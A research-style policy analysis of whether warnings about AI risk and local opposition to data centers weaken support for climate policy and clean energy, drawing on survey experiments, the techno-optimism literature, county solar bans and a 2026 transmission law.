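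Praise for AI had a larger effect, raising support for the same subsidies by 15 points. But the favorable text was about saving energy in buildings, which is what the equipment does, while the warning was about AI in general. The favorable text also made people more willing to pay for a chatbot, although chatbots have little to do with heating. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that people may treat very different AI products as one category. They did not study whether people would put a solar farm in that category too, which is the question that matters for climate policy.

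Opinions about AI can at least affect views on other policies. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age Britons use generative AI. Those people became more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policy. This change followed from using AI, not from a warning about it, and did not involve the climate. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered for June 2026, may show more about how beliefs about AI affect views on other policies, but its main questions are about jobs, income, inequality, taxes on capital and AI regulation, not the climate.

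### An experiment that would fill the gap

Researchers could fill this gap with existing methods. They would randomly give each of five groups a text of about the same length:

1. a neutral article about something else;
2. a warning that advanced AI could escape human control;
3. the same warning, signed by a well-known climate organization;
4. a warning that data centers raise electricity bills;
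5. a warning about a future pandemic.

The pandemic text serves as a frightening text unrelated to AI. If it lowered concern about the climate as much as the AI warning did, the cause would be fear in general. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether a climate organization loses support by giving the warning itself, which is what the strategists disagree about.

| If this is true | Researchers should find |
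|---|---|
| AI worry displaces climate worry | Climate worry falls after the AI and pandemic warnings |
| Fear spreads from one danger to another | Climate worry rises after the AI and pandemic warnings |
| Warnings about AI reduce confidence in all technology | Support for solar farms and batteries falls after the AI warnings, but not after the pandemic warning |
| People connect clean energy with the data centers it powers | Support for solar farms falls mainly after the data center warning |
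| Climate groups lose goodwill by warning about AI | Support and donations fall more when a climate group signs the warning |

Most of the survey questions already exist. *Reliability generalization meta-analysis of the Climate Change Worry Scale* examines a standard questionnaire and distinguishes worry, which consists of thoughts about what might happen, from anxiety, which also includes symptoms such as nausea and sleeplessness. The survey should measure worry. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,654 people rated climate policies from 1 to 7 and could donate a bonus payment to a tree-planting charity. A researcher could replace the charity with the climate organization that signed the warning. The survey should also ask whether people would accept a solar farm or power line near their home.

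The experiment would have to be large because support for climate policy is hard to change. The letters from the future, which AI wrote in the voice of someone living with a warmer climate, did not increase it. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.3 points on a typical seven-point scale. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many people, or nearly 1,600 per group and 8,000 in all.

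Even groups of 1,600 might not reveal a loss of support among technology-minded supporters of climate action, whom the cautious strategists worry about most. If they make up a fifth of the public, each group would include only about 320 of them. Identifying such people with a short questionnaire and recruiting extra ones would be cheaper than making the whole survey five times as large. The researchers should also question everyone again a few weeks later, since an effect that disappears by then would matter only if campaigners kept repeating the warning.

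A survey of the public couldn't measure how investors or construction unions would react, and reading one article couldn't reproduce the effect of hearing the same movement warn about AI for years. But a clear result in either direction would be better evidence than the strategists have now.

In at least one of their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important they considered other issues facing society. Their article does not list those issues or report the answers, but the data are public. If the issues included climate change, anyone could check whether reading about extinction by AI made participants consider it less important.

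## Whether faith in technology raises or lowers climate engagement

Nobody has tested whether warnings about AI weaken support for climate policy. Researchers have tested whether people do more for the climate when they expect technology to succeed, as strategists who want a confident, hopeful movement assume. Most of the evidence suggests that this expectation leads people who already accept that climate change is a serious problem to do less, though a technological remedy can make the problem easier for skeptics to accept.

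### Scientists who expect a technological solution

In October 2026 Fabian Dablander of the London School of Economics and several co-authors published *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions*, which uses a survey of 9,199 scientists in 115 countries. They measured optimism by asking whether the scientists agreed with one statement, "Advances in technology will largely solve the problems caused by climate change." Just over a quarter agreed and 44 percent disagreed, according to Daily Baltic's *Tech-optimistic scientists are less likely to act on climate* (2026).

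The optimists were 23 percent less likely than more skeptical colleagues to take civic action, such as signing petitions or demonstrating. They were also 18 percent less likely to make large changes to their own lives, such as flying less or switching to a plant-based diet. (An earlier draft gave 28 and 20 percent.)

These are relative differences. If 26 of every 100 skeptics joined a protest, a 23 percent gap would mean about 20 of every 100 optimists did. These numbers are realistic, since Green Queen's *Four in 10 Scientists Don’t Eat Meat Out of Climate Change Concerns* reports that 23 percent of all scientists surveyed had joined legal protests. Averaged over all civic actions, participation was 3.2 percentage points lower for each extra point on the optimism scale. On a five-point scale, that would put the most and least optimistic scientists about 13 percentage points apart.

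Optimism was most common among scientists on the political right and in the natural and applied sciences. Climate scientists were no less optimistic than others, yet *Climate Actions by Climate and Non-Climate Researchers* (2024), another analysis of the same survey, found that they reported considerably more advocacy and activism. Other influences, such as knowing the subject well, can evidently outweigh any effect of optimism.

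The wording of the statement also matters. Ball (2026), in *“Tech Optimism” Vs. Realistic Hope*, believes technology will largely solve the problem but rejects the idea that future inventions make effort now unnecessary. A scientist who thinks today's solar panels and batteries are good enough, if governments build them quickly, might agree with the statement, and so might one who is waiting for fusion power. The first has a stronger reason to sign a petition, but both count as optimists in the survey.

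### Why the survey cannot show what causes what

According to UC San Diego, the researchers sent about 250,000 emails and received just over 9,000 replies, a response rate of less than 4 percent. Scientists who care about the climate had more reason to reply, so the survey is a poor guide to how many scientists are optimists. It could also misstate the gap between the two groups. The true gap would be larger than the survey found if only the most active optimists replied while skeptics of all kinds did, and smaller if inactive skeptics were the ones who ignored the email.

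Even a perfect sample would leave the cause uncertain. According to the paper, an increase in optimism "decreases engagement", but the survey shows only a correlation, and the influence could run the other way. A scientist who doesn't want to give up flying may find it comforting to believe that cleaner planes are coming. Politics could also explain the correlation, if scientists on the right are more confident in technology and less fond of demonstrations. Researchers can adjust for political views they have measured, but not for every difference between people.

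*Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change*, a Dutch study of the general public, tried to estimate the causal effect of techno-optimism. The 23,395 participants said whether they would give 1 percent of their monthly household income to address climate change, or €40 for a household with €4,000. Being a techno-optimist reduced the probability of being willing by an estimated 18.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 15.6 to 20.7). The effect was much smaller on the political right, where few people were willing to pay anyway.

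The estimate comes from a structural causal model, in which researchers specify which factors they think influence others, then adjust for those that could affect both the belief and the behavior. If they leave out an important factor, such as a general dislike of paying for public causes, the estimate will be wrong however many people they survey, and the narrow confidence interval doesn't account for that error.

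The Dutch study also defined techno-optimism more strictly, as the belief that innovation alone is enough to solve the climate problem. Someone who believes this has an obvious reason to keep the €40. Both studies are about people who expect technology to solve most or all of the problem. They provide little evidence about people who simply like technology, and none about AI enthusiasts.

### Anderson's case for changing how people live

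The climate scientist Kevin Anderson thinks faith in technology hides how little time is left. In *Technological Optimism and the Unspoken Abandonment of Paris* (2026), he calls rapid deployment of low-carbon technology indispensable but far from sufficient. Even to stay below 2°C of warming, he argues, global emissions would have to fall much faster than they did at the peak of the Covid pandemic, year after year. That would require people to consume less as well as use cleaner equipment.

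His argument depends on the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before it passes a temperature limit. If the budget equals 20 years of current emissions and emissions fall in a straight line, the world has 40 years to reach zero, because emissions average half their current level over that time. If the world first waits five years for a better technology while emissions stay at their current level, 15 years' worth of the budget remains. The time for cutting emissions to zero then drops from 40 years to 30, so emissions have to fall faster each year.

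Critics of Anderson's comments asked whether putting lifestyle change ahead of technology would weaken democratic support for climate action and so lead to smaller cuts in emissions. Former British prime minister Tony Blair had made a similar complaint in 2025. *Techno-optimism alone won’t fix climate change* (Martiskainen, 2025) quotes his claim that voters resent "financial sacrifices and changes in lifestyle" when they know the effect on global emissions is minimal. The critics also pointed out that few countries have ever deliberately chosen to consume less, whereas solar power has grown from a marginal technology into a mass-market one.

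Anderson accepts that winning public support would be difficult, but his reply rests mainly on the lack of time and on fairness. Wealthier British households use four to five times as much energy as less wealthy ones, so strict rules could concentrate on frequent flights, SUVs and second homes and leave most people's lives alone. That might make the policy more popular than a general call for sacrifice. But the lack of time does nothing to persuade voters, who can reject a program even if it is physically necessary.

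British surveys partly support both sides. King's College London surveyed 4,027 people in August 2025 and found that support for taxing people who fly more, the kind of measure Anderson recommends on grounds of fairness, had fallen since 2024. Support had also fallen for taxes on environmentally damaging foods and for low-traffic neighborhoods, which restrict through traffic on residential streets. But support for subsidizing electric cars, which require no lifestyle change beyond driving a different car, had fallen too. Voters seem to have become less supportive of climate measures generally, including technological ones.

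In the same survey, 44 percent said they would be more likely to vote for a party committed to strong climate action even if it raised energy costs. British politicians may not realize this. *Politicians vastly overestimate opposition to climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) describes a study that found a persistent gap between what members of Parliament think the public wants and what polls show. Some of the democratic objection to Anderson may come from politicians' mistaken beliefs about voters, though the fall in support for particular measures is real.

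### Rejecting the problem because of the remedy

The case for technological optimism is stronger for people who doubt that climate change is a serious problem. In the United States, these doubts are closely connected with views about government. In *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science*, Lewandowsky, Gignac and Oberauer (2013) found that conservatism and belief in free markets strongly predicted rejection of climate science. Partisan differences are larger among people who are better with numbers, according to *Reasoning about climate change*, so lack of ability does not explain the rejection.

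Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, suggested that people judge a problem by its proposed solution. A conservative who hears that climate change requires taxes and regulation has a motive to conclude that the problem is exaggerated. They had Republicans and Democrats read a statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, along with a proposed policy. When the policy was regulation, such as a carbon tax, 22 percent of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market and innovative green technology, 55 percent did. The policy did not affect Democrats' answers.

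A 33-point gap is very large for this kind of research, and a small experiment can easily exaggerate an effect. The friendlier policy also combined technology with free markets, so Republicans may have been reacting mainly to the absence of a tax. If so, a large public program to build clean energy might not reassure them.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) ran a larger test in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Participants read about geoengineering as a supplement to cutting emissions, about stricter limits on emissions, or, in the control group, about something unrelated. They then all judged the validity of the same climate study. People with opposing cultural values disagreed less about the study after reading about geoengineering. They were also slightly more concerned about climate change than the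 control group, so the idea of a technical remedy did not make them complacent.

Both experiments suggest that climate groups can get skeptics to listen by talking about things engineers can build. They don't suggest that the groups must also be optimistic about AI. It is also uncertain whether choosing a better remedy to talk about changes minds outside an experiment. The review *Political enablers of ambitious climate policies* describes the evidence on whether framing can overcome political divides as inconclusive.

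### Whether a promised fix weakens support for cutting emissions

Economists use the term moral hazard when protection against a risk makes people less careful, as when a driver with full insurance parks on a bad street. Climate campaigners fear that promises of carbon removal or geoengineering will have the same effect. Lancaster University's *Why relying on new technology won’t save the planet* reports that the Lancaster researchers Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson think this has already happened, in a long cycle in which new technological promises have enabled delay. Their argument is about targets and policies, though, and experiments on whether ordinary people relax when they hear such promises have had mixed results.

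BPS's *Want people to care about the environment?* (2014) reports a series of experiments in which students read a short newspaper article about science. One version praised medical advances and new technologies to combat climate change, and the other cast doubt on scientific progress. Students who read the first version were less likely to behave in environmentally friendly ways. But comparing the two versions cannot show which one changed behavior. Praise may have made some students complacent, or doubt may have made others feel they had to act themselves.

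Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) found the reverse of moral hazard when they gave more than 650 people in Germany a chance to buy carbon offsets, which pay for emissions cuts elsewhere. They report in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* that people who had learned about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet bought more offsets than people who hadn't. The idea probably alarmed them by suggesting that the problem must be serious if scientists were considering something so drastic.

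*The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 984 American adults. People who read about machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air saw climate change as less of a threat, which indirectly lowered their support for policies to cut emissions. This pattern was stronger among conservatives, though other effects of the text partly offset it in some cases. Reading about planting forests did not make climate change seem less threatening, and it increased conservatives' support for cutting emissions.

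So a promised technological fix seems to weaken support for climate action when it is reassuring, but not when it is alarming or clearly only a supplement. Jensen Huang's advice to "lean into AI" is reassuring. Campaigners for a wind farm are doing something different, because they are asking people to act now.

### Fear and hope in climate messages

Campaigners have argued for decades about whether frightening people motivates or paralyzes them. The best-known evidence for paralysis is *Apocalypse Soon?* by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011). They reasoned that many people believe the world is basically fair, and that when a warning that innocent children will suffer threatens this belief, people may protect it by doubting the warning.

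Feinberg and Willer gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more skeptical of warming after reading about the consequences and less skeptical after reading about the solutions. In a second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences suggesting that the world is either just or unjust, then watched frightening videos about warming. Those who unscrambled the "just" sentences became more skeptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions. The result is often cited as an argument against frightening climate messages, but the two experiments had only 142 participants in total.

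Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested a much larger sample of 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of 11 interventions, mostly short texts or writing exercises, or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and support for climate policies from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. They could also search up to eight dull pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

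The effects on opinion were small. The intervention that raised belief most, by 2.3 points, made climate change feel closer to people's own lives. The one that raised policy support most, by 2.6 points, had people write a letter for a child they knew to read in the future.

Doom-and-gloom messages increased information sharing the most, by 12.1 percent. But they also reduced the number of trees people planted, and they lowered support for climate policy among people who started with low to moderate belief in climate change. A frightening post can therefore spread widely while making some doubtful readers less supportive of climate policy.

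The fall in tree planting may exaggerate the harm. The interventions that reduced it also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five other interventions increased tree planting, but some negative effects remained.

The closest the study came to a simple promise of a better future was probably a message about how effective collective action can be. That message raised policy support among people who already had modest to high belief in climate change. Among firm skeptics, it strengthened belief but did little for policy support.

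Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, compared the effects of imagining bad and good futures. They randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to 17 interventions or a control group. In four of the interventions, people imagined and wrote about a future scene involving either themselves or a fictional character. The scene was set in either a bad future that followed from failing to address climate change or a good one that followed from acting. Each of these four groups had about 375 people. Everyone in the study then rated whether they intended to do more or less of 12 things, such as eating vegan meals, volunteering and donating.

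Imagining a bad future for oneself increased these intentions more than anything else in the study. It also made people angrier, more afraid and more aware of the risk. Imagining a bad future for someone else also increased them, but neither of the good futures produced a clear increase. Letter writing came a close second and raised hope and determination along with anger, which suggests that fear and hope can coexist.

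Imagining good futures may still have had an effect too small to detect with groups of this size. People had brought those futures about by acting, so the lack of a detectable effect doesn't show what a promise of technological rescue would do. Spending several minutes imagining a flooded home is also quite different from glancing at a grim headline.

The larger problem is that the participants only stated their intentions. Dablander, Lange and colleagues objected in a published reply, *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, that Sinclair's team had not measured behavior. In a survey described in Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, 37 percent of people said they were willing to donate to the conservation group WWF, but only 4 percent did so when they had the chance. Dablander's own survey also relied on what scientists said about themselves,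 but saying that one has been to a protest is better evidence than saying that one might go.

Hopeful messages have not worked much better than fearful ones. Two experiments in *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of “The 2024 State of the Climate Report”* tested language that stressed people's ability to make a difference. This language hardly changed attitudes or intentions overall, though it modestly improved them among Democrats when the text read like journalism.

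### Different audiences and different responses

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the results are separated by who received the message and what the researchers measured.

| | People who accept climate change | People who doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Already high, so messages add little | Can rise when the remedy is one they like |
| Policy support | Rises slightly after letter writing or messages about collective action | Can fall after frightening messages |
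| Sharing information | Rises after frightening messages | Also rises after frightening messages |
| Personal effort | Lower among those who expect technology to solve the problem | Little evidence, and few are willing to pay anyway |

Campbell and Kay mainly changed what skeptics believed, while Dablander's survey mainly compared what fairly committed people did. The same speech about new batteries could persuade a doubtful Republican that climate change is real and a committed activist that other people are already solving it. Separating belief from action also makes Feinberg and Willer's result easier to reconcile with Sinclair's, because fear can make some people doubt the science and others more determined to act.

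For the movement's own activists, losing some faith that technology will solve climate change seems unlikely to do much harm. It might even do some good if optimism causes inaction, since someone who stops counting on fusion may join a campaign for wind power. But this would happen only if warnings about AI changed what people expected of climate technology, which nobody has shown. The loss of faith could also do damage if it turned into despair, because people who believe that nothing will work may not campaign at all.

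Confidence in clean technology matters more for people outside the movement, whose votes and consent climate policy also needs. Pairing a frightening message with a remedy they dislike risks putting them off. A climate group that warned conservatives about both AI and warming, and proposed regulation for both, might lose their support on both issues. It could reduce that risk by naming specific projects it wants to build, such as a power line or a geothermal plant, and by keeping its case for climate science separate from its views on AI.

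These studies measured petitions, diets, donations, opinions and tree planting, but none measured whether people would accept a solar farm near their homes, which is the kind of engagement that building clean energy requires most. A techno-optimist who flies often and never protests might welcome a nearby solar farm, while a devoted climate activist might organize against it.

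## Whether opposition to data centers spreads to clean energy

The fight over data centers could hurt climate policy without changing anyone's opinion of the climate. If opposition to a data center leads a county to ban solar farms too, the county loses clean power. A few places have moved in this direction, and Haq calls the spillover onto clean energy "alarming". But nobody appears to have counted how many solar or wind projects it has stopped.

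### How a data center fight reaches a solar farm

Data center companies often want solar power because developers can build it quickly, so residents may see a solar farm as part of the data center. Heatmap News' *Why Data Centers Are Turning People Against Renewables* reports that Alabama lawmakers considered banning all solar because of a single project, which would offset the electricity demand of a large Meta data center. Residents may be less willing to give up fields for a solar farm that serves Meta than for one that powers their own town.

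They may also worry about paying for the power lines. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new data center accounts for 10 percent of a utility's demand and needs a $100 million line. If the utility splits the cost in proportion to demand, the data center pays $10 million and the other customers pay $90 million for a line they didn't need before. Those customers have a good reason to oppose the line, even if it would also carry wind power.

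Some complaints apply to both data centers and clean energy projects. Kim Georgeton, a Republican who ran for lieutenant governor of Ohio, objects to anything that takes farmland out of use, "whether it be with data centers or solar or wind". Reagan Farr, who runs the solar developer Silicon Ranch, says that "Stop Solar" groups on Facebook hardly distinguish between AI, data centers, Bitcoin and renewables. In Oklahoma, opponents of wind farms and data centers protested together at the state capitol in March 2026. Some carried signs against the confidentiality agreements that data center developers use.

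Some counties and towns that pause data centers are also blocking solar, wind and battery projects, according to Heatmap News. This may be easy for a county board, since one ordinance can cover several kinds of development. Solar can also be a convenient substitute target. In Missouri, a senior Republican state senator proposed tight limits on solar while under attack for having defended data centers.

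Environmentalists might normally defend renewable energy projects, but some are less willing to do so when the power is for a data center. Matthew Eisenson, who works on legal defense of renewable energy at Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, says in Heatmap News' *Renewables Swept Up in Data Center Backlash* that environmentalists can support a solar farm that will eventually replace a coal plant, but it is "another thing" if developers build it purely to meet extra demand from data centers.

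Whether that distinction makes sense depends on what would happen without the solar farm. If the data center would burn gas instead, the solar farm prevents those emissions, just as it would by replacing an old gas plant. If the data center could not open without the solar farm, the solar farm prevents no emissions. Residents and campaigners usually cannot know which is true.

A solar developer can also lose its customer when a data center is canceled. Local opposition has led to the cancellation of 37 percent of the data centers it has targeted, according to Heatmap News' *Democrats’ Growing Divide Over Data Centers*. Some of the companies behind those projects may have planned to buy clean power, and a solar farm without a buyer has trouble getting a loan. But if a canceled data center would have run on gas, the cancellation helps the climate.

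### The solar ban in Mecklenburg County

The most detailed case is Mecklenburg County, in rural Virginia. Its Board of Supervisors banned new solar projects indefinitely and began rejecting those already in permitting. Microsoft, which already had a base in the county, was building a large data center complex there. After weeks of reporting, Heatmap News concluded that this sudden growth was apparently driving the backlash against renewable energy.

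Data centers were not the only cause of the county's opposition to solar farms. Heatmap's risk database already rated the county as likely to oppose renewable projects. Soil had washed off the construction site of Grasshopper, a large solar farm, and apparently polluted a nearby creek. Dominion Energy, which operates the farm, later acknowledged the problem.

The Virginia chapter of the Sierra Club also had an awkward ally in the county. It had worked against data centers with Friends of the Meherrin River, a local citizens' group that was a key supporter of the solar moratorium. Tim Cywinski, the chapter's communications director, said he would not "tout the gospel of solar" while helping residents fight a data center, because his job was to listen to their concerns and help them be heard.

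That is a sensible way to keep a coalition together, but it means one of the state's main environmental groups may be silent when a county board discusses solar. No one can tell whether the group could have prevented the ban by speaking up. Cywinski thinks solar companies "messed up" in much of rural America and gave communities an excuse to group them with less welcome developers.

In York County, South Carolina, opposition spread from clean energy to data centers. Residents were already angry about Silfab Solar's solar panel factory, and their anger strengthened calls to pause a data center proposed by QTS. So when a county opposes both, we can't assume that opposition to the data center came first.

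### Separating new opposition from old

Opposition to wind and solar power was common before most Americans had heard of a data center moratorium. Since at least 2023, counties and townships in New York have passed more laws restricting solar than those in any other state. Heatmap News reports fewer than a dozen such laws in 2023 and roughly 40 in 2024. The national campaign for a data center moratorium began in October 2025, so it cannot explain that increase. More plausible causes are federal subsidies, which encouraged developers to propose more solar farms, and Donald Trump's 2024 presidential campaign.

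The best national figures come from Heatmap Pro, Heatmap News' database of local conflicts. The site's *Data Centers Are Now More Controversial Than Wind Farms* counts more than 270 data centers that have faced opposition, compared with 258 onshore and offshore wind projects. Opponents have contested nearly twice as many solar projects as data centers, which implies around 500. The contested data centers would use more than 51 gigawatts of power, nearly as much as the contested solar farms could produce.

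Data centers overtook wind only recently, after opposition to them grew suddenly over the previous year, so many of the wind and solar disputes are probably older than the data center backlash. But the published totals do not separate disputes by cause. They are compatible with data centers having provoked 5 percent of 500 solar fights (about 25 projects) or 30 percent (150 projects). They also include projects that opponents contested but did not stop.

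The cases that Heatmap describes don't establish whether opposition to data centers spreads to clean energy either. Alabama and Missouri had proposals, Oklahoma had a protest, and Mecklenburg had a ban with several causes. The reporters were looking for examples of spillover, so they had little reason to describe counties that rejected a data center and then approved a solar farm.

Researchers could estimate the size of the effect by comparing similar counties with and without a proposed data center. Suppose, for illustration, that both groups used to reject 30 percent of solar projects. If the rate later rose to 45 percent in counties with a data center proposal and 40 percent in the others, data centers would account for about 5 points of the 15-point rise. The other 10 would come from whatever made solar less popular in both groups. The comparison would miss solar farms that developers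 never proposed because a moratorium was in force.

In a Heatmap survey from the fall of 2025, Republicans and independents said one convincing reason to oppose data centers was that they "might require wind or solar farms to be constructed nearby". Nuclear plants were just as convincing a reason, and new gas plants were even more convincing, so voters may simply dislike having any power station near them. Clean energy made a data center much more popular in the campaign polls of 2026, but those questions were about replacing fossil fuels, not about building a solar farm nearby.

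### Demands that help clean energy

Opposition to data centers can also increase demand for clean power if governments respond by attaching conditions to construction. Campaigners who call for a moratorium often ultimately want such conditions. Ben Dziobek, founder of the Climate Revolution Action Network in New Jersey, wants the state to pause data centers and then make the largest technology companies pay for new clean energy. About 60 organizations in the state supported a pause.

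By late May 2026, several states had tried to set conditions, with mixed results, according to Heatmap News.

| State | Condition on data centers | Progress by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Pay for their share of electricity demand | Law passed in 2025 |
| Vermont | Rules to keep power affordable, with some limits on fossil fuels | Passed by the legislature |
| Pennsylvania | At least a third of power from "clean" sources by 2035, in exchange for faster permits | Announced by the governor |
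| Illinois | Pay for their power and use zero-carbon sources | Stuck in committee |
| Washington | Similar to Illinois | Not passed before the session ended |

A condition on cost is easier to win than one on clean power, since it appeals to anyone with an electricity bill. Pennsylvania's clean power condition is optional and weaker than the governor's earlier goal that the state's utilities get half of their electricity from carbon-free sources by 2035.

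Hannah Flath of the Illinois Environmental Council considered a moratorium politically impossible in the state and preferred the Illinois bill. But the campaign for a moratorium was useful, because it put pressure on legislators and made the bill look like a middle ground. If legislators react that way, a demand that a climate group would never win could help it win something else. The Illinois bill's lack of progress shows that pressure isn't always enough.

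Some members of Congress also wanted conditions on data centers. Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed in February 2026 to guarantee that data centers would not raise consumers' rates. An April fact sheet from Rep. Tonko's office describes the House version of the Power for the People Act, which would create a separate queue for data centers seeking a grid connection and prioritize those that bring new power plants and batteries, reduce pollution and create good jobs.

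Conditions like these could worsen the spillover in one respect, because residents would see new solar farms being built for data centers. Haq thinks clean energy advocates should admit the connection instead of talking only about lower bills. Haq also concludes from earlier fights over clean energy that projects stall when a community bears the burdens without sharing the benefits.

### The transmission law of December 2026

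The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill that Congress approved on December 1, 2026, is the clearest example of a law that reflects both anger about data centers and support for clean energy. President Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

The law's most important parts for clean energy concern long power lines. Evergreen Action, a climate group that supported the law, explains in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) that a high-voltage line needed approval from every state it crossed, while a gas pipeline needed it only from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Permits for a line could take up to 17 years, compared with under three for a pipeline. The group estimates that the United States needs about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage lines a year to clean up its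 grid. The country built about 300 miles in 2024.

As introduced in the Senate, the bill let the same federal commission approve transmission lines that are in the public interest (DiGangi, 2026, *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting*). It also had rules for sharing the cost of lines. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, told DiGangi that these rules were probably the most important part, because he hoped they would lead to more cooperation and less finger-pointing (DiGangi, 2026, *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*).

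The law also protects existing federal permits, which matters to wind developers because the Trump administration has tried to stop their projects. But Heatmap News points out that it has an exception for threats to "public health, interest, or safety". Opponents of offshore wind were already trying to blame a turbine off Rhode Island for a fatal shipwreck in 2019.

The law directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Utilities must report separately how much power they sell to data centers, and states can use the extra revenue to lower other customers' rates (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). States and utilities may also charge data centers higher rates than other customers, according to Heatmap News' *The Senate Permitting Deal Contains a Data Center Double Tap* (2026). In the made-up example of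 a $100 million line, the data center would pay the whole cost instead of a tenth.

Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that data centers could pay $55 billion toward transmission over about a decade, $35 billion more than under the old policy. Grid Strategies, a power consultancy, produced the estimate with funding from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures.

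Neither the payments nor the faster permits require a data center to use clean power. A company can still build its own gas plant and stay off the grid, and higher grid charges give it another reason to do so. Evergreen Action expects fewer companies to do this, because many build gas plants only to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and new lines would shorten the wait. RMI, an energy research organization, found that connecting to the grid gives data centers cheaper energy, though the new charges should narrow that advantage.

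Critics of the law expect it to help gas more than clean energy. In MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), Jen Duggan of the Environmental Integrity Project argues that extra pollution from fossil fuels will probably outweigh the benefits for renewable energy. Oregon's two Democratic senators tried to add a ban on data centers on public lands, and wanted their party to wait until the next Congress, when it would have more seats. In Heatmap News' *The Big Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill Is Headed to Trump’s Desk* (2026), Harder said that clean energy would win if it competed on equal terms. Whether it does will depend partly on how quickly the first power lines are built.

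The backlash probably helped the law pass, because supporters of the bill could present changes to permits as a way to make data centers pay. The Senate passed it 62 to 33, with 15 Democrats in favor, about two weeks after the midterms. But the payment rules were in the bill before the November vote, and several of the strongest critics of data centers opposed it. Hawley was one of two Republican senators to vote no. The Sierra Club, whose Virginia chapter had fought data centers county by county, asked the House to reject the bill.

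### AI, electricity bills and farmland

Warnings about what AI systems might do seem to cause very little of the spillover. The people in Heatmap's reports complain about lost farmland, secretive companies and electricity that will go to somebody else. Farr includes AI among the things that solar's opponents dislike, but describes their complaint as distrust of large institutions, similar to that of the Occupy Wall Street protesters against banks. None of the opponents quoted mentions AI escaping human control.

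Many of the people extending their anger at data centers to solar are conservatives, who are unlikely to have followed the example of a progressive climate group and might well have opposed the panels anyway. Progressive groups bear more responsibility where they help build a local coalition and then stay out of its fight against solar, as in Mecklenburg, or where they popularize moratoriums that a county board can easily extend to other projects.

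The choice of argument also affects whether opposition spreads. If a climate group attacks a data center for covering farmland or bringing heavy industry to a quiet county, residents can use the same argument against a solar farm. Complaints about diesel exhaust from backup generators or a gas plant next door don't apply to solar farms. A warning that AI could kill millions is even harder to turn against solar power, except where the panels would power AI data centers.
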